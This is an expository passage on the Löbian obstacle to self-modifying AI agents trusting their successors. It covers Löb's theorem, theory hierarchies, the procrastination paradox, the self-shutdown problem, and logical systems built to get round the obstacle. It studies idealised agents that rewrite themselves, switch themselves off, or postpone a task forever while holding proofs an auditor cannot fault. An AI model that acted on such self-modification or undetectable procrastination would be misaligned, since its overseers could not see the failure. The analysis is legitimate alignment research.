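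Line 7 is the soundness assumption that if there is a proof that Santa Claus exists, then he exists. It follows that if L is provable, Santa Claus exists, which is line 8. But line 8 is what L states, so T has proved L. The proof of L that line 6 only assumed therefore exists, and by line 8, Santa Claus exists.

Without line 7, the argument stops at line 6. A consistent theory can therefore prove □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. It cannot prove 0 = 1, for example, so it cannot prove the whole schema.

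Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, comes out as the case where φ is a contradiction. Take φ to be 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, the statement

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

is equivalent, in T, to ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove this instance of the schema. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. The discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* makes the same step with different numbers. "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", and Löb's theorem applies to the second form.

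Gödel's theorem is enough to stop A1 in the register example, because A1 would need a proof of consistency to rule out the pair 1 and 1. Fallenstein and Soares observe that Löb's theorem gives a stronger result. Even if an agent gives up on proving that its theory is sound in general, it can't prove that its proofs about one particular bridge are reliable. If it could prove "if I can prove that the bridge will hold, then it will hold", it could already prove that the bridge will hold.

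### How far the obstacle reaches

The eleven lines do not depend on the box meaning "provable". Ahrenbach reads it as "the agent believes" and argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem. The logics of belief he examines include a rule that the agent never believes a contradiction, as well as the three facts about the box, restated for beliefs. If the agent can consider sentences like L, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs.

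Since the agent never believes a contradiction, the statement "if the agent believes a contradiction, then that contradiction is true" holds trivially. The agent believes whatever the logic proves, so it believes this statement too. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction, which conflicts with the premise that it never does.

Defenders of these logics could exclude self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences, so a logic without them would not describe human-like reasoners. But his argument also assumes a reasoner that believes every theorem of its own logic, and people do not. The result therefore gives little reason to worry about human self-confidence, though it suggests that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic.

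A more practical objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a real machine has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, following work by Andrew Critch. The paper applies it to DupocBot, a program that plays a game against programs whose code it can read. In each round a player either cooperates or defects. DupocBot looks for a proof, no longer than some limit k, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

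When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if a short enough proof that both cooperate exists, then both cooperate. This statement has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate" and □ means "has a proof within the length limit". By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, a proof of φ exists for every sufficiently large k, so both copies find it and cooperate.

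The bounded theorem helps DupocBot but not A1. If A1 could show, for every limit k, that any proof of safety within that limit is reliable, it would be able to prove even dangerous actions safe whenever k was large enough. For one fixed limit, A1 could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. But it would then be doing the successor's entire search in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

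Löb's theorem is not the only limit on checking successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure can judge, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. The paper relates this to Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. An agent could live with that limit by rejecting every change it could not verify. The same caution does not solve A1's problem with Löb's theorem, because A1 would reject even a copy of itself whose code it understood completely.

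It is less clear how much this matters for actual AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They still expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's code, because logic describes source code well. If they are right, the obstacle could affect even systems that do most of their reasoning in other ways.

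### Weaker and weaker successors

A1 cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same theory, T, or a stronger one. Suppose A1 could prove that a theory T′ is consistent and that T′ proves everything T proves. Any contradiction in T would also be in T′, so A1 could conclude that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can do this only if T is inconsistent. In the straightforward construction, A1 can therefore vouch only for successors whose theory is weaker than its own. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle, and attempts to get round it involve less straightforward theories.

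There is no difficulty in vouching for a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a theory that the builders accept. Fallenstein and Soares use the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. T₁ consists of T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀, which T₁ simply takes as a set of axioms. T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. In general, Tₙ₊₁ consists of Tₙ and all statements of the form

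for every number m, □ₙφ(m) → φ(m),

where □ₙ means "provable in Tₙ" and φ(m) is any statement about the number m. The theories in this series are all consistent, given a further assumption about very large infinite sets that set theorists commonly use for such purposes.

An agent that uses T₇ can vouch for a successor that uses T₆, because the schema for T₆ is among its axioms. That successor can vouch for one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀, which has no axioms of this kind. It can still act, but it can't justify another rewrite by the same argument, so it would have to reject a version of itself that differed only in sorting lists faster. Fallenstein and Soares treat even leaving the code unchanged as a choice of successor, so the agent can't use the argument to vouch for its unaltered self at the next step.

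The builders could start from a higher number, or even above all the finite levels. Let Tω contain the axioms of every theory in the series T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on. An agent that uses Tω can vouch for any Tₙ, but not for Tω itself, so its first successor must use some particular Tₙ. If n is a million, the line can continue for at most a million more rewrites.

Tω₊₁ adds the soundness schema for Tω, and the construction continues from there. Logicians number these levels with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, …, then ω + ω, and so on.

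Suppose the first agent starts at level ω + ω. Its successor must be at a lower level, say ω + 1,000. After 1,000 more rewrites, the line reaches ω. The next successor must be at a finite level, say 1,000, and after another 1,000 rewrites the line reaches T₀, for a total of 2,002. Larger numbers would have made the line longer, but the first agent would have had to choose the first number before it knew how many rewrites its line would need.

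No starting level avoids this, because the ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty collection of them has a smallest member. If a line of successors went on forever, each at a lower level than the one before, its levels would form a collection with no smallest member, which is impossible. Every line therefore ends after finitely many steps, however large its starting ordinal, so the agent lacks the indefinitely tiling trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want.

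### What the weaker theories cannot prove

The line also loses some mathematical ability with each step down. Goodstein sequences show how much an agent can lose between one level and the next.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that no number larger than 2 appears. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3 in the same way, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The process continues with the base rising by one each time.

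Suppose the sequence starts from 3, which is 2 + 1 in base 2. The first step replaces the 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, giving 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The base is now 3, so the second step replaces the 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, giving 3 again. This 3 is smaller than the new base, 4, so replacing the base no longer has any effect, and the sequence falls to 2, 1 and 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 behaves very differently. In base 2, 4 is 2². Replacing each 2 with a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next terms are 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every sequence built this way reaches 0.

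For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, the next theory in the hierarchy, T₁, can prove the general statement. T₁ can prove that, for every starting number m, T₀ has a proof that the sequence from m reaches 0. Since T₁ includes the soundness schema for T₀, it can then conclude that every sequence reaches 0.

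Suppose a machine accepts any whole number from its user, computes the Goodstein sequence that starts from that number, and switches off a motor when the sequence reaches 0. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that the motor will eventually stop, whatever number the user enters. If the agent hands over to a successor that uses T₀, the successor can prove this only for one starting number at a time, so it couldn't approve the machine for every number that a user might enter.

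Few engineering problems resemble this one, and a successor might do a lot of useful work before noticing the loss. But an agent usually builds a successor to be more capable than itself, and here every successor is worse than its parent at proving things, even if it is much faster and better informed.

### Accepting a proof on sight

Löb's theorem does not show that T is unsound, or that a successor using T would do anything wrong. Mathematicians who accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic have good reason to believe its theorems. But they reason from outside the theory, and an agent confined to the theory cannot reproduce their argument in full.

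The theorem also does not prevent an agent from accepting φ when it has an actual proof of φ. In the register example, A0 could find the numbers 2 and 6 and send them to A1 with a proof that they are right. A1 would check the proof and then write the numbers itself. It would not need the soundness schema, because it would have proved the statement in its own theory. This can be very useful, since checking a proof is often much quicker than finding one. But A1 has to examine every proof, and A0 never acts on its own.

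A similar arrangement can govern self-modification. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that may change the rules by which they run, provided that each change comes with a proof. A small, trusted program checks the proof and accepts the change only if the proof is valid. The change can therefore come from an entirely unreliable source, whether a person, a language model or a search procedure.

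In Amin's main example, the system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level runs the one below. A program can change how the level above it works, but the proof must show that the change adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. One proposal lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, gives 24. The checker accepts this change, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The checker rejects it because no proof exists that it preserves the old behaviour.

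Amin's system only has to trust proofs it has checked, so changes of this kind do not run into Löb's theorem. It can even change the conditions for admitting changes at one level, as long as the proposal passes a check at the level above. But the program that checks the proofs is outside this process, and the trust in it comes from people. To replace that program, the system would need grounds for relying on proofs that the new checker had not yet accepted. Amin leaves open which systems and checks cannot work together, and lists the theory of repeated reflection among the questions for logicians to settle.

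## How an agent with faulty self-trust behaves

When an agent that cannot prove its own reasoning sound examines that reasoning, its behavior depends on the rule its designers gave it for choosing actions. Under some rules, it makes itself weaker or shuts itself down. If the designers supply the missing trust as an axiom, it can postpone its task forever while proving at every step that it will succeed.

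### Weakening itself on reflection

Suppose the agent that writes pairs of numbers into registers now reasons in PA+2, meaning Peano arithmetic with the first two layers of soundness axioms from the hierarchy described earlier. PA+1 has only the first layer. At each step the agent chooses which program will run next, and it may choose only one that it can prove will either reach the goal or leave the registers untouched. If several programs pass, it takes the one with the strongest theory.

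At the first step, the agent considers keeping its own source code. That code acts on proofs in PA+2, so to approve it the agent would need the soundness schema for PA+2, which it doesn't have. It does have the schema for PA+1, so a version of itself that uses PA+1 passes the test, and the agent installs it.

At the second step, the new agent reads its own code and has the same problem. It can prove that PA is sound but not that PA+1 is, so it installs a version that uses PA. At the third step, the agent has no soundness axioms left and cannot approve even a copy of itself.

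The agent has now rewritten itself twice because it looked at its own code. Nothing in its surroundings had changed, and neither rewrite made it faster or better informed. It no longer has PA+2 and can no longer prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

It is a theorem that, if PA+2 is consistent, the first agent cannot prove the soundness schema for PA+2. The slide from PA+2 to PA is an illustration, because it also depends on the agent having the ability to rewrite itself and a rule that requires a proof even for keeping the same code.

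Designers could change the rule so that the agent may keep its current code without proving anything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works roughly this way, keeping its code until it finds a proof that new code would do better. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine gets stuck in a different way, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a worthless proof and adopt a plan because of it, and that plan might happen to be the best one available. To prove that a rewrite would do better than staying the same, the machine would have to rule out this possibility, and it can't. So it may keep its old code even when its designers can see an obvious improvement.

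### Shutting itself down

The agent whose proof system has weakened to PA still has to choose what will run next. It cannot prove that it is safe to keep running. Suppose it can prove, from facts about its power supply, that the registers will stay untouched if it switches off now. Only switching off passes the test, so the agent switches itself off.

In *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post collecting ideas from a MIRI workshop, Demski calls this the AI suicide problem. According to Demski, most logical agents with a strong safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe. An agent that starts with PA reaches this point the first time it examines its own code, while the agent that started with PA+2 reaches it at the third step.

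The agent gives up a lot by stopping. With the payoffs described earlier, writing a pair is worthwhile whenever it is more than about 98% likely to be right. People who accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic are much more than 98% confident that the agent will never write a wrong pair. But the agent's rule doesn't take such confidence into account, so the agent treats an action it cannot prove safe the same as one it knows to be dangerous.

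Switching off can also cause harm. If the agent runs the pumps that keep a mine dry, the mine will flood when the agent stops. The agent then cannot prove that either stopping or carrying on is safe, so its rule permits neither. The designers have to specify what it should do in that case, and the agent will do it without a proof that it is safe.

The self-shutdown problem is a prediction about a family of designs, and Demski does not prove it for all of them. The theorem behind it covers only what the agent cannot prove. The agent's behaviour depends on which actions need a proof and whether a provably safe action is available.

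Demski also uses the problem to test whether an agent can trust exactly itself, rather than a slightly altered version. Waterfall designs, in which every agent can approve a child slightly different from itself, fail. These agents want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code, though they don't need to destroy themselves, because the line of children has no end. A design called model polymorphism passes, but Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit, since it trusts its later versions only because they are later.

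An agent that keeps running can also suffer from too little trust, though less dramatically. Demski imagines an agent that has almost run out of internal storage. It proves a difficult statement φ and writes φ in a notebook. A week later it needs φ again and finds the note. It can infer that it proved φ, and therefore that φ is provable (□φ), but it cannot infer φ from □φ. Unless it also wrote down the proof, it has to prove φ again, even though the note is correct.

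### Postponing the task forever

The designers of an agent that kept switching itself off might try to give it the trust it lacks. The simplest way would be to add the soundness schema for the agent's own theory to its axioms. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) and later work by Fallenstein and Soares describe what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successors this much.

In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is fine. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, and it waits. It reasons the same way at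 every step, so it never presses the button.

The formal derivation is short. Let V(press) be the value of pressing now, which is 1. Let V(wait) be the value of waiting, which equals the value of whatever the agent does at the next step. The agent waits if it finds a proof in its theory T that V(wait) ≥ V(press), and otherwise it presses. T then proves each of the following:

1. At the next step, the agent either presses or waits.
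2. If it presses then, waiting now leads to a press, so V(wait) = 1.
3. If it waits then, it has found a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so □(V(wait) ≥ 1).
4. □(V(wait) ≥ 1) → V(wait) ≥ 1.
5. By lines 3 and 4, if the agent waits at the next step, V(wait) ≥ 1.
6. By lines 2 and 5, V(wait) ≥ 1 in either case, so waiting is at least as good as pressing.

Line 6 is the proof that the agent was looking for, so the agent waits. The whole argument depends on the assumption in line 4, which is an instance of the soundness schema for T. The other lines follow from the agent's code and the description of the button.

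The definition of V(wait) is also circular. If the agent waits at every step, the definition reduces to V(wait) = V(wait), which is true for any value. In the story, the actual value is 0 because nobody presses the button, but the derivation never uses that fact.

An agent that uses standard set theory, without the extra schema, cannot justify line 4, so it fails to prove that waiting is good enough and presses the button at the first step. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory solves the procrastination paradox. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

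The agent that weakens itself also presses the button, but two steps late. While it uses PA+2, it can prove that a successor using PA+1 will get the button pressed, so it hands over to that successor. The successor then hands over to an agent using PA for the same reason. The agent using PA can't prove that another agent using PA would get the button pressed, so it presses the button itself. The task can't be put off forever because the line of successors has to end.

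Because of this contrast, researchers have often presented the problem of trusting successors as one of avoiding the Löbian obstacle without running into the procrastination paradox. Demski considers this view incomplete, because model polymorphism and a modified waterfall avoid both problems but still seem unsatisfactory. The original waterfall design avoids the Löbian obstacle but procrastinates, which Demski traces directly to the agent's trust in itself. The agent believes that its future self will satisfy the goal, so it is always willing to wait.

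### A failure without a contradiction

By Löb's theorem, a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent and proves every statement, so the agent in the derivation could also prove that waiting is a mistake. Agents can procrastinate without any contradiction, however, so the inconsistency does not rule out the agent's trust as the cause of its behaviour.

Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It concerns an infinite series of theories R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, all extending Peano arithmetic, in which each theory proves the soundness of the next, so none has to prove its own soundness. According to the theorem, if such a series exists, every theory in it has only nonstandard models.

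A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which the theory's axioms hold. Peano arithmetic is meant to describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but its axioms also hold in larger collections, called nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. A theory that has only nonstandard models is false of the ordinary numbers, so it is unsound even if it is consistent.

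The button story gives a proof, provided that a formula of arithmetic can describe the whole series. Suppose agent n uses Rₙ and presses the button unless it can prove in Rₙ that some later agent will press. Agent n knows that agent n + 1 will either press or have a proof in Rₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press. Since Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ is sound, agent n can conclude that a later agent will press in either case, and it therefore waits. The same argument works for every n, so nobody ever presses, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

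Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed such a series. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) points out that their theories are consistent but unsound. Each theory proves that somebody presses the button at some time. It can also prove, by checking the agents' calculations, that nobody presses it at step 0, step 1, or any other particular step. These statements never produce a contradiction, because a finite proof cannot combine infinitely many of them. They are all true together in a nonstandard model, where the press happens at one of the extra numbers, which no clock will ever reach.

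These agents believe they are succeeding. At every step, the acting agent has a valid proof that somebody will press the button, which would give it the highest value it could get. An auditor who checked the proof would find that each line follows from the axioms. An outside observer could not refute the agents by watching longer, because even after a million steps the press might still come later. The observer would have to notice that every agent waits for the same reason. Self-shutdown is much easier to detect, because the machine stops, and successive weakening shows up in the agent's axioms.

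Whether an agent can safely trust its successors also depends on the type of goal. Fallenstein constructed a different series of theories, all of them sound, in which each proves that the next is consistent. Agents using these theories can trust an endless line of successors when the goal is to prevent something, such as the destruction of the world. If the world is computable and somebody destroys it at a particular time, this can be proved in Peano arithmetic by calculating what happens up to that time. A successor that had proved "nobody ever destroys the world" would then be using an inconsistent theory, so knowing that its theory is consistent is enough to rule out this error. Consistency is not enough when the goal is to press the button eventually, because there is no particular time at which that goal has failed.

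### Whether the paradox matters in a finite world

The Procrastination Theorem concerns idealised provers in a world that never ends. Commenting on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader doubted that real agents could keep leaving a task to their successors forever, and found it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems. Another pointed out that the argument shows how each step depends on the next but gives the chain no starting point. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent sets an order of succession that must end, some agent will eventually press the button.

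This objection holds for agents that know their time is limited. Suppose the agent knows that step 1,000 is the last. At that step it has no later self to rely on, so it presses.

It also helps if waiting has a downside. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of breaking down before each new step, and takes this into account. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, while pressing now is worth 1. As long as its theory is consistent, the agent cannot prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it presses immediately. But if its model of the world leaves out its own breakdown, it may wait until it breaks down at step 400, without ever pressing the button. The paradox therefore matters most for goals without a deadline and for agents that overlook the downside of delay.

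Designers could penalise delay by making later results count for less. A participant in the forum discussion thought one could probably prove good behaviour under such a rule, but was unsure whether people would want it. The rule implies that there is some length of time after which a wonderful civilisation could die and the outcome would be almost as good as if it had continued indefinitely.

The paradox also arises without proofs. The forum post applies it to agents with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that predict the results of other computations. Let bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise it may press or not. If some bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, because it cannot be larger. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every bᵢ must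 therefore be 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if no agent ever does.

This is again a mathematical result about an idealised model. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has the paradox in almost the same form. They take this as evidence that the problem depends only on whether an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough, not on the details of how the agent works. That conclusion is plausible, but it goes beyond the theorems, which concern particular formal systems. MIRI says only that work on provers may lead to insights about more realistic agents.

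A puzzle from Demski's post suggests that excessive self-trust can do harm even when the future is finite. An agent faces a difficult decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. It seems the agent could save time by doing a as well.

A commenter objected that the same reasoning would let a trusted predictor make the agent do anything. As an informal example, suppose the predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, but nobody has checked whether a is safe. Demski responded by limiting the puzzle to copies that made the decision on their own, or to chains of copies that start with one that did. The commenter proposed a more general requirement, that for every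 decision some particular version of the agent must have done the checking. The agents waiting at the button violate this requirement because each relies on a later agent to press it.

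## Logical systems built to get round the obstacle

In the hierarchy T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each theory justifies trust in the one below it, so every line of successors eventually reaches T₀. Builders might hope to avoid this by numbering the theories in the other direction, so that each justifies trust in the next and there is no last theory.

### An endless series that fails

Let U₀, U₁, U₂, … be an infinite sequence of theories, each consisting of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for the next theory. An agent that uses U₀ could approve a successor that uses U₁, which could approve one that uses U₂, and so on. Successors are not obviously weaker than their parents, and none of the theories includes its own soundness schema.

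Every theory in this series is inconsistent. The general result covers any series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic and that a computer can list. If Peano arithmetic proves, as a single general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent, the theories cannot all be consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit this result to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay.

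For the series above, the argument is short. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the statement "at least one theory in the series is consistent", and reason in S:

1. Pick a theory in the series that is consistent, and call it Uₙ.
2. Uₙ contains the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. Uₙ therefore proves that at least one theory in the series is consistent.
4. Uₙ also contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves everything that S proves. Since Uₙ is consistent, S is consistent.

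S proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem S is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes the statement added to it, which means it proves that every theory in the series is inconsistent. Since what Peano arithmetic proves is true, every theory in the series is in fact inconsistent.

Endless series of sound theories do exist, including the one Fallenstein built for agents that only have to prevent something. The argument doesn't rule them out because Peano arithmetic cannot prove step 2 for the whole series at once, even though each theory proves the next one consistent.

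### Trust on a condition about set theory

Herreshoff repaired the series by attaching a condition to each theory's trust in the next. This is the original waterfall design, which procrastinates over the button. Its theory Wₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and every statement of the form

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every number m, □ₙ₊₁φ(m) → φ(m).

ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for sets, and □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Wₙ₊₁". An agent that uses W₇ can check that the number 7 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and conclude that W₈ is sound. Its successor does the same with the number 8. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the check succeeds at every handover. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it always will, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. This blocks step 2 of the argument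 above.

The logician Albert Visser used almost the same condition in his own construction, and Łełyk and Walsh's consistency proof for that construction carries over to W₀. Suppose that W₀ were inconsistent. Then ZF could prove that it is, by verifying the contradiction. But ZF can also prove that if ZF were inconsistent, W₀ would be consistent. In that case, some smallest number n would code a contradiction in ZF, Wₙ would be plain Peano arithmetic, and W₀ would be Peano arithmetic with n layers of soundness axioms, which ZF can prove consistent. ZF could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent. So W₀ is consistent if ZF is.

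The drawback is that every agent in the line believes that ZF is inconsistent, which follows from Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement "every theory in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves A. Then each Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. If Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁, then Wₙ also proves ZF inconsistent. If it does not, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, and Wₙ can prove the inconsistency by decoding n. A is therefore true in both cases. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □A → A and, by Löb's theorem, proves A.

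Each agent therefore expects some later number to encode a contradiction. Although its line of successors never actually ends, the agent expects it to end at that number, because the theory with that number would give no grounds for trusting the next theory.

This mistake can affect ordinary decisions. Suppose a pump runs until an attached computer, checking one number after another, finds a contradiction in ZF. The agent will certify that the pump eventually stops, but the pump will run for ever. As with the button, the mistake affects only claims that something will eventually happen.

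A cleverer condition would not remove the problem altogether. A theory is 1-consistent if it never wrongly proves that a search will succeed, and Visser's theories lack this property. A 2-consistent theory also never wrongly proves statements such as "some program on this list runs for ever". *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) shows that no computer can list an endless series of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent, although such a series is possible for 1-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh find series for 2-consistency that no program can generate, but a builder could not use those. If a program can generate an endless line of agents in which each fully trusts the next, some of those agents must therefore have theories that prove falsehoods.

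### Fallenstein's constant κ

Fallenstein's design, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present in the same 2013 paper, gives every agent in the line the same theory. It was originally called parametric polymorphism, and Demski later called it model polymorphism. The design is easiest to understand through the example of an agent that has to prevent disasters.

The theory, P, is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies. For each statement φ(κ), which may also mention other numbers, P has the axiom

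if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1),

where □ means "provable in P". The agent may therefore trust its own theory, but whatever it takes from a proof it has not seen comes back with κ reduced by one.

At each step, the agent takes an action only if it has proved in P that the action leads to no disaster during the next κ steps, counting the present one. Suppose it considers handing over to a successor with exactly the same code, and knows that the successor will find some action that passes this test. It can reason as follows:

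1. The handover itself causes no disaster at this step.
2. At the next step, the successor will act on a proof that its action leads to no disaster for κ steps.
3. If κ > 0, the axiom gives κ − 1 steps without disaster, starting from the next step.
4. With the present step, that makes κ steps.
5. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.

So the handover passes the test. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, and no agent in the line has to use a weaker theory. The table shows a parent that acts at step 1 and hands over three times.

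| Agent | Acts at step | Safe steps that it proves for itself | Safe steps that the parent can count on from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | κ | κ |
| First successor | 2 | κ | κ − 1 |
| Second successor | 3 | κ | κ − 2 |
| Third successor | 4 | κ | κ − 3 |

If κ were 10, the parent could rely on 10, 9, 8 and 7 steps, all ending at step 10. Each successor starts with a full κ of its own, so the line of successors does not run out.

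Löb's theorem does not apply, because it needs an axiom that leads from □φ(κ) to φ(κ) itself. Induction shows that P is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they begin with "if κ > 0". If the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything P proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms mean when κ is n + 1. "No disaster during the next κ steps" is therefore true for every value of κ, so someone outside the system can conclude that there will never be a disaster.

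The agent cannot draw that conclusion, or even prove that κ is above 0. Its builders cannot fix this by adding κ > 0 as an axiom, because P would then prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in P, and by Gödel's theorem P would be inconsistent.

Fallenstein's agent also has trouble trusting copies of itself. Suppose a copy, in the same situation at the same step, has proved that an action is safe for κ steps. The agent can infer only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, one fewer than its rule requires, so it must repeat the whole search. This is why Demski says the agent trusts copies about future decisions but not the current one. The agent can use another device's theorem about a bridge if the theorem doesn't mention κ, because the agent's rule requires nothing when κ is 0.

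The design works better for preventing things than for achieving them. Suppose the agent must press a button, and acts only on a proof that, if κ > 0, somebody will press it within κ steps. Waiting fails when κ is 1, so the agent presses at once and avoids the procrastination paradox. But if the agent must build a road that takes three steps, every plan fails when κ is 1, so it could never approve one. Its designers would have to give it a different rule.

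### A theory that includes its own consistency

The logician Dan Willard began publishing a different kind of exception in 1993. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes his method, which is to add a self-referential axiom to a theory: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one." Adding this axiom to Peano arithmetic produces a contradiction by Gödel's argument, but Willard found theories weak enough to include it and remain consistent.

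These theories have to restrict multiplication, among other things. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument relies on code numbers that grow quickly, and a theory can't guarantee that those numbers exist unless it can prove that every two numbers have a product. Starting from 2, ten doublings, which need only addition, give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Willard's theories can still verify that 2 × 6 = 12, because they treat multiplication as a relation that holds between some triples of numbers, without guaranteeing that every pair has a product.

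Whether a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on the method of proof. An ordinary proof can use any statement already proved to derive another. A semantic tableau starts from the negation of the statement to be proved and breaks it into parts, branch by branch, until every branch contains a contradiction. Some theories that prove that every two numbers have a sum can also prove their own consistency under tableau proofs. Under ordinary proofs, no natural theory that proves even that every number has a next one can prove its own consistency. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, attributes this limit to Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris.

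These exceptions are fragile. Tableau reasoners can normally derive every instance of the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ". Willard shows that if they may instead use all these instances as axioms, the theory with the self-referring axiom becomes inconsistent. The added axioms don't change which ordinary theorems can be proved, but they shorten proofs, which matters because the self-referring axiom makes a claim about all the proofs the method allows.

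Willard does not design agents, but his axiom supplies the grounds A1 lacked in the register example for ruling out a proof that 1 + 1 = 8. His self-verifying theories can also prove a lot about numbers. For every extension of Peano arithmetic, he can construct one that proves versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number has this checkable property". But an agent using such a theory could not approve a machine that multiplies whatever two numbers a user enters, because it could not prove that any two numbers have a product. The theory also proves only its own consistency, which is weaker than soundness, so the agent would have no general reason to believe a successor that promised to finish a task eventually.

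Willard also discusses a result of Sergei Artemov that does not weaken arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves infinitely many theorems, each stating that a particular part of Peano arithmetic cannot prove 0 = 1, and the parts together make up the whole. An agent could use these theorems to approve a successor confined to one of the parts, but that successor would again be weaker than its parent.

### Acting on a proof that the agent has not seen

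Another way around the obstacle is to change what the agent may act on without changing its beliefs. Suppose that whenever φ permits an action, so do □φ, □□φ and so on. The agent still does not believe □φ → φ, but it behaves as if it did. Demski's post calls this the box-ignoring system and credits the idea to the mathematician Nik Weaver.

The system solves the notebook problem. An agent that finds φ in its notes can still infer only □φ, but □φ is now good enough to act on. The system does not let the agent imitate a copy of itself. According to Demski, the agent can prove that the copy had a proof of safety with some number of boxes in front, but it cannot learn how many by watching the copy. The system also does not solve the original problem of approving a successor.

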